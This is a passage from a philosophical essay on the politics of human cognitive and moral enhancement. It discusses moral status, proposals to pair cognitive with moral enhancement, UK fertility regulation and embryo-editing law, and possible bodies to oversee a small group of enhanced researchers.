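The original 200 enhanced researchers could not bring any of this about by voting. They might still do it by other means, such as writing the software that everyone uses or designing financial products that hardly anyone understands. But they would have trouble justifying it. Wikler's third premise is tempting because most people benefit when a majority arranges society to suit itself. An arrangement that suited 200 people and left 999,800 unable to cope could not be defended that way, and the obvious remedy would be to change it.

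An enhanced majority would have both the votes to restrict the rights of the unenhanced and a justification for doing so. If 900,000 of a million citizens were enhanced and voted together, the other 100,000 would lose every election by nine to one, even with equal political rights. They would have to rely on constitutional protections, courts, or disagreements among the enhanced. Democratic oversight would by then mostly consist of enhanced people supervising each other.

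If enhancement worked only before birth, the unenhanced would have decades of warning. Suppose that parents enhanced every child from now on, that equal numbers were born each year, and that everyone lived to 80. Enhanced people would become a majority of adults after about 49 years. If parents enhanced only half of all children, enhanced people would never become a majority. An effective drug or implant for adults could produce an enhanced majority within a few years. While they were still a majority, the unenhanced could write protections into the constitution, but a large enough enhanced majority could later amend them.

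### Whether the enhanced would matter more

Wikler's enhanced majority restricts the unenhanced to protect them. A more alarming possibility is that the unenhanced would count for less. Moral status is how much a being counts morally in its own right. Most people think a person has a higher moral status than a rat, and would let a laboratory kill rats, but never people, to test a drug. A post-person is a hypothetical being whose moral status is higher than a person's.

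The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that enhancement could produce post-persons. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, quotes extensively from Buchanan's *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have their moral status because they can act on reasons and hold one another accountable.
2. This capacity is a threshold, so once someone has it, having more of it makes no difference to status.
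3. Enhancement would only give people more of it.
4. Therefore, enhanced people would have the same moral status as everyone else.

Buchanan can support the second premise by pointing out that people already differ widely in how well they reason, yet hardly anyone ranks their moral status accordingly. But Agar weakens this evidence with a distinction borrowed from the philosopher Thomas Douglas. Above a strong threshold, no improvement changes moral status. Above a weak threshold, moderate improvements don't change it, but a very large one might. Agar compares a weak threshold to a language school, where the students in the intermediate Spanish class vary a good deal but a much better speaker belongs in the advanced class. If everyone alive today is in the intermediate class, they would all be equals whether personhood is a strong or a weak threshold.

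David DeGrazia challenges Buchanan by comparing people with animals. He imagines a population in 2145 who are impartial whenever morality requires it, are hardly ever weak-willed, and judge as well under stress as at leisure. Ordinary people seem haphazard as moral agents to them. DeGrazia argues that they would have about as much reason to rank themselves above ordinary people as ordinary people have to rank themselves above animals.

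Buchanan answers that people can account for what they do and dogs cannot. DeGrazia replies that accountability comes in degrees, because owners expect a trained dog not to bite their friends, and parents expect a small child not to hit. The dog is a poor example because it responds to training and nobody asks it for its reasons. The child is a better example, but most people think a small child's life matters as much as an adult's, which is awkward for any view that ties status to accountability, including Buchanan's.

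DeGrazia tentatively proposes giving up levels of status. Douglas (2012), in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, calls this the Interests Model. Under it, all sentient beings have equal status, but some are owed more because they have more or stronger interests. The unenhanced should not find this very reassuring, because if enhanced people lived longer and richer lives, their interests might also be stronger, and they could win many conflicts without any claim to higher status.

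*Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (McMahan 2009) treats the dispute as one about how many lives must be saved to justify killing someone. Most people think it wrong to kill an innocent person to save others, but would allow it if enough lives were at stake. McMahan supposes that the required number is a thousand. If there were beings even further above humans than humans are above animals, it might be permissible to kill one ordinary person to save only 900 of those beings, while it might take 2,000 ordinary lives to justify killing one of them.

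McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that merely improving existing capacities wouldn't raise anyone's status. But he thinks enhancement might create new capacities, as evolution produced self-consciousness from simpler animal abilities. For instance, someone might directly experience another person's mental states while reflecting on them from her own point of view. McMahan also finds it "too congenial to be true" that humans happen to occupy the highest level. That is a fair reason to suspect bias, but it doesn't show that a higher level exists.

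Agar thinks people should defer to sincere enhanced beings about moral status. He compares this to his belief that 0.999 recurring equals 1, which he holds because better mathematicians say so, although it still strikes him as absurd. The comparison is shaky because mathematicians gain nothing from the answer and thousands of people can check the proof, while the enhanced would be ruling on their own privileges. If the capability gap were radical, no unenhanced person could tell whether they were sincere.

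Buchanan also doubts that the existence of post-persons would harm everyone else. Douglas argues that Buchanan's response to these worries fails, and offers a different one. He grants that ordinary people might lose some immunity to permissible harm, but denies that this must make the overall distribution of immunity worse. It might not in McMahan's example, where nine people in ten become post-persons and have twice as much immunity as before, while the remaining tenth have slightly less. Someone who cares about total immunity could welcome this change, but not someone who cares about equality or the worst off.

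Agar thinks it would be wrong to create post-persons at all, because ordinary people would become liable to be sacrificed and get nothing in return. He infers this partly from how badly animals have done since humans appeared. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, objects that humans often mistreat animals, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would always act rightly. Post-persons might therefore owe ordinary people compensation and provide it. Douglas also imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add people to a world that contains only other animals. People would make the animals' lives worse, but creating people isn't obviously wrong, since many would have rich and fulfilling lives. The same could be true of post-persons. This argument is about whether to create post-persons, and it would offer little comfort to an unenhanced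 citizen who had to live among them.

### Equal status without equal power

Even if Buchanan is right, equal moral status would not guarantee anyone a vote. A ten-year-old girl has the same moral status as her parents, but she can't vote, and they make most of her important decisions. Foreign residents have the same moral status as citizens, but most countries exclude them from national elections. Moral status mainly limits what others may do to a person, so a share in deciding what everyone must do needs its own justification, such as Christiano's argument for an equal say.

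In *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, Gray (2020) reports Buchanan's worry that enhanced people might cooperate in ways that others could not join, and might gain a richer set of rights even if everyone had equal status. Buchanan compares them to bridge players, who may reasonably leave out people who can only play Go Fish. Such exclusion seems acceptable for a research team or a private firm, but it is much less acceptable for a state, because people left out of a card game can play another one, while people left out of the electorate still have to obey the law.

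Gray thinks that radically enhanced people would have a lower moral status than everyone else, because they could control their own mental states, including pain, and so would be less vulnerable. Few people would conclude from this that the unenhanced should get extra votes.

Wikler's paternalism does not easily extend to voting either. A trustee can protect a person's pension from her own mistakes, but taking away her vote protects her from almost nothing, because one vote in a million hardly ever changes the result. Taking the vote from all the unenhanced would probably harm them, given Dahl's point that governments neglect people who can't vote. An enhanced majority would therefore have to argue that it was protecting other people from incompetent voters.

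Brennan makes that argument for an exam, and his pass mark could rise just as Wikler's threshold could. If the enhanced made taxes and public contracts as complicated as their pensions, they could say that the basic political knowledge of 2026 was no longer enough to vote responsibly. A citizen who passed the exam at 40 might fail it at 50. This argument is harder to resist than Mill's because it doesn't require anyone to claim that superior people deserve more power.

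Voters don't need to understand everything governments do. Few people today can explain how a central bank sets interest rates, but they can still vote against a government when prices rise sharply. The ability needed to vote would therefore rise more slowly than the ability needed to govern, and unenhanced people would probably lose their chance of holding office long before there was a good case for taking away their votes.

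Moral standards could rise as well. According to *Moral enhancement and those left behind*, widespread moral enhancement would make it harder for unenhanced people to do anything praiseworthy or to avoid blame, because others would judge them by what enhanced people do. An unenhanced councillor could then lose her seat for negligence even if she were as careful as any councillor today.

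## Deciding who may be enhanced, and on what conditions

An enhanced majority could arise only if the state allowed it or failed to prevent it. The earliest way a public body can act is by controlling access. The council in the invented country could forbid enhancement, restrict it to the 200 researchers, or let every adult buy it. It could also attach conditions. Philosophers have most often discussed requiring people to become more moral before they become cleverer, or at the same time.

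### Persson and Savulescu on misuse

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, defend an argument that the two philosophers first published in 2008. It runs roughly as follows:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, allows smaller and smaller groups to harm millions of people.
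3. In a huge population, a few people will want to do this unless humanity is extensively morally enhanced.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not yet possible, and won't be soon.
5. Therefore, until it is possible, faster scientific progress is in one respect a change for the worse.

Persson and Savulescu most fear an act that would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. A few states acquired the power to do this when they built nuclear weapons, and Persson and Savulescu expect biological weapons and other technologies to give it to many more people this century. Because human morality evolved when people lived in small groups and had only simple tools, they doubt that it can prevent such an act. They want researchers to look for drugs or genetic treatments that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. At first they thought everyone should have to take a safe and effective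 treatment, but they later dropped this requirement.

Harris (2010) rejects the first premise in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. He points out that in 2009 a passenger overpowered a man who was trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board, and that this took no longer than a mass shooting. Smallpox vaccines have also saved lives on the scale that the disease once took them. Persson and Savulescu reply that most drivers could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, but hardly anyone gets a daily chance to save as many. They add that rescuing people benefits them less than killing them would harm them, since the people on the airliner could still die the next day.

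They seem to be right, but the first premise matters less than the long dispute over it suggests. Even if harming is generally easier, the danger from a new weapon depends on whether defences keep up with it. Harris thinks cognitively enhanced scientists might produce a vaccine against an engineered virus in time. He also cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that an incompetent person could cause a disaster as easily as a wicked one. Persson and Savulescu accept this, and claim only that moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger, not that it would be enough.

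### Harris on the cost of delay

Harris is more persuasive about the harm waiting would do. If governments held back cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement worked, people would go on dying of diseases that faster science might have cured. Nobody knows how long the wait would be. Even after someone had invented a moral enhancement, it would take years to reach everybody, and finding out whether it had prevented any attacks would take longer still.

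Suppose a disease kills 2,000 people a year in the invented country, and enhanced researchers would find a cure five years sooner than anyone else. Enhancing them would save 10,000 lives. If it also added one percentage point to the chance of an attack that killed all one million citizens, it would cause 10,000 deaths on average, as many as the cure would prevent. Nobody has real figures for either the benefit or the risk. Persson and Savulescu would add that killing everyone also prevents future generations from existing, so even a much smaller risk could outweigh the cure.

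They also deny having proposed to put cognitive enhancement on hold. They conclude that faster science is worse in one respect, which means it could still be better overall. Elsewhere they speculate that technological development has been for the worse overall since about the middle of the last century, as long as people can't handle its products responsibly. But they think that the search for moral enhancement is urgent and may need cognitively enhanced scientists, so a pause would be self-defeating. They ask why research can't be both faster and partly directed towards moral enhancement.

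Harris's reading had some basis, because the 2008 article said that everyone would have to be morally enhanced before the risk went away. Harris doubts that a separate moral treatment is needed. Racism, for example, rests partly on false beliefs, which education and clearer thinking can correct. Persson and Savulescu answer that people often know what is right and still don't do it, and that greater intelligence would not obviously change this.

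### Researchers first, volunteers later

Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, try to turn the idea of steering research into a policy. They argue that delaying cognitive enhancement would also delay moral enhancement, since the second depends on scientific advances that the first would speed up. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, had raised much the same difficulty. Gordon and Ragonese set three requirements for any proposal:

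1. It must take seriously the danger that cognitively enhanced people could cause a catastrophe.
2. It must take account of what people lose when cognitive progress slows down.
3. It must not delay moral enhancement unnecessarily.

They think that Persson and Savulescu meet only the first requirement, although the 2011 reply comes close to meeting all three.

Their own scheme has two stages. In the first, cognitive enhancement is available, under careful regulation, to researchers trying to develop safe and effective moral enhancement, while the general public has to wait. The researchers can still publish their methods and results, since the restriction covers only the enhancements.

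The second stage begins if, and only if, somebody develops a safe and effective moral enhancement. Anyone may then have it, and the state encourages people to take it but doesn't force them. Cognitive enhancement also becomes available to the public, but only to people who have already accepted moral enhancement. For Gordon and Ragonese, a further benefit of this rule is that it gives ambitious people a reason to accept a moral treatment they would otherwise refuse.

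If the invented country adopted the scheme, its 200 researchers would have to study moral enhancement instead of crop disease. If they never succeeded, the second stage would never begin, and they could remain the only enhanced people in the country.

### Four objections to the scheme

Some of the first researchers to receive cognitive enhancement might be evil, and no moral enhancement would exist yet. Gordon and Ragonese reply that people who want to destroy humanity are much rarer in a small, carefully selected group than in the whole population. They would also require psychological screening to exclude deeply dangerous people. Some people with lesser moral flaws could still pass, such as a researcher who might use extra intelligence to commit fraud. Psychologists would decide what to measure.

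The point about numbers holds for a randomly chosen group. Suppose that one person in a million would commit mass murder if given the means. A country of a million people would have about a 63% chance of containing at least one such person, while a random group of 200 would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance. But researchers are not a random group, and someone planning an attack would have a good reason to apply. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, although outside scientists later found the laboratory evidence inconclusive. Screening might catch such a person, but they are so rare that psychologists would struggle to test whether it works.

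Enhancements might also leak from the laboratories to the public. Gordon and Ragonese accept this risk and argue that it is smaller than the risk of never developing moral enhancement. If one person in a million is a potential mass murderer, as assumed above, a leak to 10,000 random people would have about a 1% chance of reaching one. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how likely the research is to succeed. Existing attempts at moral enhancement have had mixed effects at best, so the council could reasonably ask for better evidence before accepting it.

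Another objection is that the scheme assumes lone geniuses make scientific discoveries, when large teams now make many of them, as with the detection of gravitational waves in 2015. Gordon and Ragonese answer that a team does better when each member does their task better, and that memory and concentration also help people check one another's work. This seems right, provided that the enhancement improves real work as well as laboratory tasks.

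Gordon and Ragonese's reply about inequality is less convincing. Bostrom and Roache worried that a cognitive elite could gain a great deal of power, and Sparrow worried that the morally enhanced could end up with more than their share of it. Gordon and Ragonese say their first stage is less open to Bostrom and Roache's worry because it restricts enhancement to a minority. But a small enhanced minority is an elite, and although the restriction limits how many people have an advantage, it may make the advantage more valuable to them.

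In the second stage, Gordon and Ragonese rely on moral enhancement being open to every volunteer. A citizen who distrusted it could refuse, but he would have to go without cognitive enhancement too. If most of his neighbours accepted both, he could end up like the unenhanced saver who can no longer manage his own pension. Gordon and Ragonese concede that some inequality would remain, but argue that it would probably be less bad than the existential danger. That may be true, but their defence of the scheme then depends heavily on Persson and Savulescu's original argument.

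The scheme also doesn't fit enhancement before birth. An embryo can't volunteer, so the state would have to either let parents accept moral enhancement on the child's behalf or forbid them to choose a cleverer child.

### What a regulator would have to decide

Gordon and Ragonese call for careful regulation but don't describe a regulator. They don't say whether experts, politicians or citizens drawn by lot would choose the researchers, who would hear an appeal from a rejected candidate, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

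The move from the first stage to the second would be especially hard to regulate. Somebody has to declare that a moral enhancement is safe and effective, and the people who know most about it will be the enhanced researchers who developed it. They would have an interest in announcing success. The council could ask outsiders to repeat the trials, but they would still need an agreed measure of whether someone had become more moral. Without one, they could make the mistake Sparrow warns about, of seeing an improvement because they expected one.

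A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog raises a more general difficulty for Persson and Savulescu. If people are as morally deficient as the two philosophers claim, any institution people design to run a moral enhancement programme will be deficient too. But it would be rash to enhance people before anyone had written the rules. The problem is much less serious if later legislators can correct the first set of rules, as they already do with the rules that imperfect people write for surgeons and pilots.

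### The British fertility regulator

The United Kingdom's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) already controls access to techniques that affect people before birth. It regulates fertility treatment and research on human embryos. Parliament set it up through a 1990 Act. It licenses and inspects clinics, and can act against those that break the rules. It works independently of the government and gets its money from licence fees, treatment fees and a small government grant.

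The HFEA does not license enhancement, but its system is a useful model because it divides the decision between several bodies. Parliament lists the purposes for which a clinic may test an embryo, the HFEA decides which genetic conditions meet the legal test, and the clinics do the testing. *Emerging technologies in embryo and gamete testing* (Mincheva, 2026) summarizes the clinics' licence conditions, which include testing only for genetic conditions that the HFEA has expressly authorized and not using the results to choose a child's sex for social reasons.

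The regulator also has ways to revise its decisions. A committee of scientific advisers follows new techniques, and an approvals committee meets every month. According to the HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 21 January 2026* (2026), the approvals committee was reviewing the list of single-gene disorders for which clinics may test. Treatments have improved, so some of these disorders may no longer be serious enough to meet the legal threshold. The HFEA also answers questions from Parliament, and in March 2026 it gave evidence to a parliamentary inquiry into egg donation and egg freezing (HFEA, 2026).

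### Mitochondrial donation, from the votes to the births

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, and children inherit them from their mothers. They carry 37 of a person's roughly 20,000 genes, and faults in those 37 can cause severe disease. In pronuclear transfer, the technique used in Britain, embryologists replace the nuclear DNA in a donor's fertilized egg with the nuclear DNA from the parents' fertilized egg. The child has the parents' nuclear genes and the donor's mitochondria, and a daughter can pass those mitochondria on to her own children.

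This needed a change in the law. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and three weeks later the House of Lords voted by 280 to 48 against an attempt to delay them. Clinics still could not start. The HFEA waited for a scientific review, and an expert panel found the techniques safe enough for clinical use, according to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Mitochondrial donation approved for clinical practice*. The regulator then approved "cautious clinical use" in 2016 and licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017, according to BioNews. No other British clinic has a licence.

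Every patient also needs individual approval. She must have a very high risk of passing on a serious mitochondrial disease and no other way to have a healthy child who is genetically hers. The approvals committee had accepted 32 patients by May 2023, according to the HFEA's *Mitochondrial donation treatment*, and 35 by July 2025. That month, the Newcastle team reported that seven women had given birth to eight babies, including one pair of identical twins, and that another woman was pregnant.

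Published counts of the women who had the treatment differ. The HFEA gives 25, and EuroFertile's *First Clinical Outcomes from Mitochondrial Donation* gives 22. BioNews' *Mitochondrial donation* reports that the clinic used the eggs of 19 women. The counts probably refer to different points in the treatment.

EuroFertile, a fertility website, also reports that doctors referred 196 women to Newcastle, which evaluated 163 of them and took 133 into its programme. Only 32 women applied for mitochondrial donation, and the regulator, the HFEA, approved all of them. Few unsuitable cases were likely to reach its committee, because the clinic and the women themselves had already reduced the number of applications, so the lack of refusals doesn't necessarily mean that the committee's review was lax. The HFEA can rely on the clinic to screen patients because it can inspect the clinic and take away its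 licence. The invented council would depend on its laboratories in a similar way if they nominated their own researchers for enhancement.

Ten years passed between the votes and the report of the births, and Harris would count that delay as a harm. Meanwhile, clinics in Mexico, Ukraine and Greece were already using mitochondrial donation to produce babies. Some of the delay was probably worthwhile, since a mistake could pass to later generations. It is hard to say how much, because eight children are too few to reveal an uncommon side effect, and the oldest are still very young.

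The British system would be harder to apply to cognitive enhancement. The HFEA can ask whether a patient risks passing on a serious disease, and doctors can answer with a genetic test. A council choosing researchers for enhancement would have to predict what they would do with their new abilities. The HFEA also has no authority over what the eight children do when they grow up, and seems not to need any, because the treatment wasn't meant to make them more capable than anyone else.

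### Editing and selecting embryos in 2026

About 70 countries forbid pregnancies from genetically edited embryos, according to Diena.lt's *Genetiškai redaguoti kūdikiai*. Britain is one of them. Its 1990 Act, as amended, bars clinics from placing an embryo in a woman if anyone has altered its nuclear DNA, though scientists may edit embryos for research if they have a licence. In February 2026 the HFEA's scientific advisers asked to bring forward their discussion of heritable editing so they could consider new publications promptly.

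In one such publication, which appeared in June, Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University edited early human embryos using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. The team detected no chromosomal damage, whereas an older technique had sometimes destroyed whole chromosomes. Hurt (2026), in *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks*, reports that the researchers still think clinical use would be premature.

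In the United States, it is illegal to make a baby from an edited embryo. Congress has imposed this ban since 2015 through a budget condition that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such treatment. The ban does not cover privately funded laboratory work. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Origin Genomics, a New York company, extracts stem cells from donated embryos and tests its gene editors on them. Preventive, in San Francisco, does similar work. These companies can therefore develop most of the technology before asking legislators to permit the final step.

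Origin's founder, Cathy Tie, wants to prevent inherited diseases and rules out editing for traits such as intelligence, according to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*. Her promise doesn't bind other companies or a future owner of Origin. If Congress lifted the ban, it would have to decide whether to permit only the treatment of disease. Bostrom and Roache's doubts about the distinction between treatment and enhancement would then become a practical problem.

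Chinese law on embryo editing was vague in 2018, when the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Guidelines forbade this, but no specific criminal offence covered it. In 2019 a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, which may deter others.

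Countries disagree much more about selecting embryos than about editing them. American companies can legally sell parents a ranking of their embryos by predicted intelligence. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine advises against polygenic screening, but its advice isn't law.

In Britain, the same polygenic embryo screening (PGT-P) is illegal even for disease. Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, explains why in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence*. A clinic may test an embryo for a serious condition only where there is a particular risk of it, usually because a parent or relative carries the relevant gene. Polygenic scores don't qualify because they compare an embryo with the general population. A clinic also may not choose an embryo using scores that a foreign company has calculated.

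Some British couples get around the ban by having their clinic carry out a lawful test and sending the genetic data to an American company, which ranks the embryos. According to BioNews' *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P*, clinics would struggle to enforce the ban if a patient asked for a particular embryo without saying why. Cristina Hickman, who founded a London fertility clinic, doubts that a judge would make a patient accept a different embryo.

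The clinics could close this gap if they were entitled to withhold the data from patients. Thompson says patients have no automatic right to it, because data that nobody can lawfully use to choose an embryo is not the patient's personal data. A reply in BioNews' *PGT-P in the UK* argues that patients generally do have a right to genetic data linked to them. If the reply is correct, the British ban will depend largely on patients' honesty unless Parliament changes the law. Thompson says parts of the Act are outdated, but leaves it to Parliament to decide whether to permit more kinds of testing.

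Access to drugs is even harder to control. Regulators approved modafinil for sleep disorders and methylphenidate mainly for attention disorders, but doctors can prescribe them for other purposes, and some healthy people buy them without a prescription. A council could much more easily license an operation that only a few clinics can perform than a pill that people can order by mail.

The council also could not control what its citizens do abroad. Suppose it forbids embryo selection for intelligence, and a couple travel to the United States, choose an embryo there and return home before the birth. The council might fine the parents, but it could hardly undo the choice. If their daughter later joined a public laboratory, the council would have to oversee her like any other researcher, by directing her work and holding her to account for it.

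## How an overseeing body could be made up

A state needs somebody to oversee enhanced people, whether or not it controls who may be enhanced. The invented country has given this job to an elected council of 15. A parliamentary committee, an appointed regulator or a group of citizens chosen by lot could do it instead, and each would be prone to different mistakes. The country would also have to decide whether enhanced people could vote for the body or sit on it.

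### Three democratic proposals

Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, but they disagree about whether democracy will help. Hughes (2010), in *Problems of Transhumanism*, traces the disagreement to the Enlightenment, when some philosophers trusted popular government and others put their hopes in enlightened monarchs. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2005 and 2007, a third of respondents did not agree that multi-party democracies with civil liberties were the best of the existing political systems.

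Some of that third may only have been unsure. The association's members also differed from the general public, since 90% of respondents to its third survey were male (Reynolds, 2008, *Transhumanists as Nihilists*). Nobody knows whether the first people to receive a powerful enhancement would be transhumanists.

Hughes supports democracy and expects cognitive enhancement, helpful software and electronic communication to strengthen it by making ordinary citizens better at knowing and pursuing their own interests. His main opponents are transhumanists who would leave government to something wiser. As Hughes reads him, Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to hand human affairs to a superintelligent machine, which would work out what everyone would want if they knew more and thought better. Hughes compares this to the Marxist doctrine that workers don't know their true interests. An overseeing body would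 have no place in such a system, because the machine could dismiss any objection by saying that the objectors misunderstood their own wishes.

Hughes's optimism depends on ordinary citizens getting the enhancements. If only 200 people had them, it would depend on those people caring about everyone else. In IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, he complains that libertarian transhumanists have little interest in solidarity between "posthumans" and "normals".

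In Transpolitica's *Superdemocracy*, the futurist David Wood defines super-democracy as the active involvement of the entire population in decisions and in the benefits of transhumanism. He thinks people who share an enhancement will understandably want some freedom to run their own affairs without asking voters who neither understand nor care about what they do. He compares this to leaving medical decisions to doctors. But he would require a broader democratic agreement where one group's activities interact with another's. He doesn't describe the institutions that would reach this agreement.

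This is a sensible division, but somebody has to decide which matters are internal. Suppose the crop researchers breed a new soil bacterium in a sealed greenhouse. They might consider this their own business, while a farmer next door would worry that the seal could fail. An enhanced group that classified its own work could avoid oversight by calling everything internal, so the overseeing body needs the power to decide.

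Samantha Atkins, an early reader of one of Wood's books, objected that superdemocracy set no clear limits on what majorities could decide, and that progress would stagnate while everyone waited for permission. She recalled votes in transhumanist groups in which only about 70% agreed that ending ageing would be good. Wood replies that government should keep out of areas that don't concern it, and that transhumanist projects would go faster with all of society's resources behind them. The prospect of those resources gives researchers on public salaries a reason to accept some direction, but not a private group with enough money of its own.

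In *Rationalized and Extended Democracy*, Molteni Tagliabue (2023) proposes a specific institution, though for scientific experts rather than enhanced people. Citizens would elect bodies of experts to make laws alongside the ordinary chambers, and would have more direct democracy through petitions and referendums. Gilberto Corbellini's preface gives examples of Italian politicians handling scientific questions badly. They endorsed two quack treatments for serious illnesses and hesitated too long over a bacterium that was destroying olive trees in Apulia.

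Corbellini also worries that voters might elect poor scientists or even pseudo-scientists. Molteni Tagliabue answers that universities have few pseudo-scientists, so they would be at most a minority if many academics stood for election. But voters wouldn't choose among academics at random, and someone who promises a miracle cure may well get more votes than a careful scientist.

Another problem with having an expert chamber oversee enhanced people is that those people would be its best-qualified candidates. Some of the 200 could win seats and then supervise their own colleagues.

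### Four possible bodies

None of these proposals describes a body that would direct particular enhanced people, so the four designs below are invented for the example country. They adapt familiar institutions to that purpose, and details such as terms of office are only illustrative. They assume the country also has a parliament and ministers.

| | Parliamentary committee | Appointed agency | Elected council | Panel chosen by lot |
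|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Parliament picks 15 of its own members, in proportion to party strength | Ministers nominate the board and parliament confirms it | All citizens vote, for five of the 15 seats at a time | A lottery among adults, balanced by age, sex and region |
| Term | Until the next general election | Six years | Six years | A few weekends |
| Mandate | Question ministers and laboratories, publish reports, propose laws | License, inspect and halt work under a statute | Set research goals, approve or stop projects | Answer one question from parliament or the council |
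| Staff | A few clerks and researchers | Scientists, inspectors and lawyers | A small office of its own | Organisers who choose the briefings and witnesses |
| Who can dismiss it | Parliament | Parliament, for misconduct or incapacity | Voters, when a member's term ends | Nobody, since it disbands after reporting |
| Typical failure | Members lack time and follow their parties | Staff come to think like the laboratories | Few people vote, so organised groups win | Whoever briefs the panel steers it |

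The committee would be cheap but would have very little time for the work. If each of its 15 members gave three hours a week for 40 weeks a year, the committee would have 1,800 hours a year, or nine hours per researcher. An agency with 50 full-time inspectors, each working 1,600 hours a year, would have 400 hours per researcher. But the committee's members sit in parliament, where they can press for a change in the law or a cut in the laboratories' budget.

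An agency, such as Britain's fertility regulator, has more time but is further from the voters. The standard worry is capture, where a regulator comes to serve the people it regulates. Enhanced researchers could capture an agency without bribing anyone. Inspectors would need their help to understand difficult results, would come to trust the ones who explained things well, and might hope to work for them later. Parliament could rotate the inspectors and ban them from laboratory jobs for some years afterwards, but inspectors would still need someone to explain the results.

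Voters would choose the elected council for this job alone, so it could claim a clearer mandate on enhancement than a parliament elected mainly on taxes and schools. But people often ignore elections to minor offices. If only a tenth of the million citizens voted, a candidate in a two-way race could win with about 50,000 votes, which a well-organised industry might be able to supply. Electing five members every two years would slow a takeover, because a group that won all five seats would still need to win again to reach a majority of eight. But it would also mean that voters could replace only a third of the council at the next election after a scandal.

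Choosing members by lot, or sortition, avoids campaigns. Molteni Tagliabue opposes choosing lawmakers this way, arguing that citizens are equal in power but not in capability. Small panels can also be unrepresentative. If 60% of citizens favour a project, a random panel of 15 would start with a majority against it about 21% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 2% of the time. Members may change their minds once they hear the evidence, so a larger panel only makes their initial views more likely to match the public's.

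Citizens' juries have already considered genome editing. In September 2022, one jury of 21 people met for four days at the Wellcome Genome Campus near Cambridge. All had experience of genetic conditions, their own or a relative's. They heard from specialists, discussed the issue, and voted on whether there were any circumstances in which the British government should consider changing the law to allow the editing of human embryos for serious genetic conditions. Most voted yes.

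The jury shows that people without scientific training can work through a technical subject in a few days and reach a decision. But the organisers deliberately chose people with a personal stake in the answer, so the result doesn't show what the British public would decide. The question was also mild, since a juror could vote yes while thinking that editing would be right in only one rare case. The verdict was only advisory, and because the jury has disbanded, it can't ask why the British ban is still in place.

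### Votes and seats for enhanced people

In *Human Enhancements and Voting*, Blodgett-Ford (2021) argues that everyone, enhanced or not, should be able to vote directly. She would eventually extend some form of vote to every living or conscious being, with representatives voting for those who can't communicate. This would include plants, which few people will want, but the case for treating enhanced and unenhanced people alike doesn't depend on including them.

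Her evidence comes mainly from American history. After the Civil War, black men gained a constitutional right to vote, but for about a century southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to keep most of them from voting. Blodgett-Ford thinks something similar could happen to either enhanced or unenhanced people. People with extreme enhancements might lose the vote because others no longer saw them as human. Unenhanced people might keep the right but be unable to use it if citizens voted through neural implants, or if ballots became too long and complicated for them to follow. The invented council faces a real risk of the second problem, because its candidates might campaign on rival research programmes that hardly anyone understood.

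The 200 researchers should probably be able to vote for the council. With one vote each, they could rarely swing an election. Being overseen is also a poor reason to lose the vote, since police officers and soldiers help elect the governments that command them.

A researcher who sat on the council would be judging her own laboratory. Anyone who works in the laboratories would have this conflict of interest, whether or not they are enhanced, but an enhanced schoolteacher would not. The council could therefore exclude anyone who had worked in the laboratories in the last five years and leave everyone else free to stand.

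Equal votes would cause more trouble if enhanced people could copy their minds. Blodgett-Ford suggests that copies controlled by a single mind should share one vote, while copies with wills of their own might each deserve one. She doubts that people would copy themselves just to win an election, because they would have to live with the copies afterwards. A determined faction might do so anyway, so it would be safer to decide how copies' votes count before anyone could make a copy.

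If most citizens became enhanced, the unenhanced would need help getting onto the council. If they were a tenth of the population, a council of 15 chosen by simple lottery would have no unenhanced members about one time in five, and in an election they might win no seats. Blodgett-Ford discusses the quotas that India's constitution reserved for lower-caste groups, in a system where all castes voted in the same electorate. The invented council could reserve two of its 15 seats for unenhanced candidates.

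If everyone voted for those two seats, the enhanced majority would decide which unenhanced people filled them, and might prefer the most agreeable candidates. If only the unenhanced voted, the winners would be more independent, but officials would have to keep a record of every voter's enhancements. Neither arrangement is attractive, though the first requires officials to check only the candidates.

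Blodgett-Ford also distinguishes two ways of representing someone who cannot speak for themselves. In American family courts, one kind of representative argues for what is best for a child, and another for what the child wants. She prefers the second kind for voting. The second kind seems right for the unenhanced too, because an enhanced councillor who claimed to know their best interests would be acting like one of Wikler's trustees.

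Her most demanding claim is that a system of government is legitimate only if the people subject to it had a say in designing it. She contrasts India, where B. R. Ambedkar, a member of one of the lowest castes, chaired the committee that drafted the constitution, with Canada, which gave the vote to some indigenous men in 1886 and took it away in 1898. Some tribal leaders had opposed the vote from the start, and correctly predicted that it would divide their nations along party lines. On her view, an unenhanced parliament would have to consult the 200 about the design of a council and reopen that design from time to time, rather than impose a council on them.

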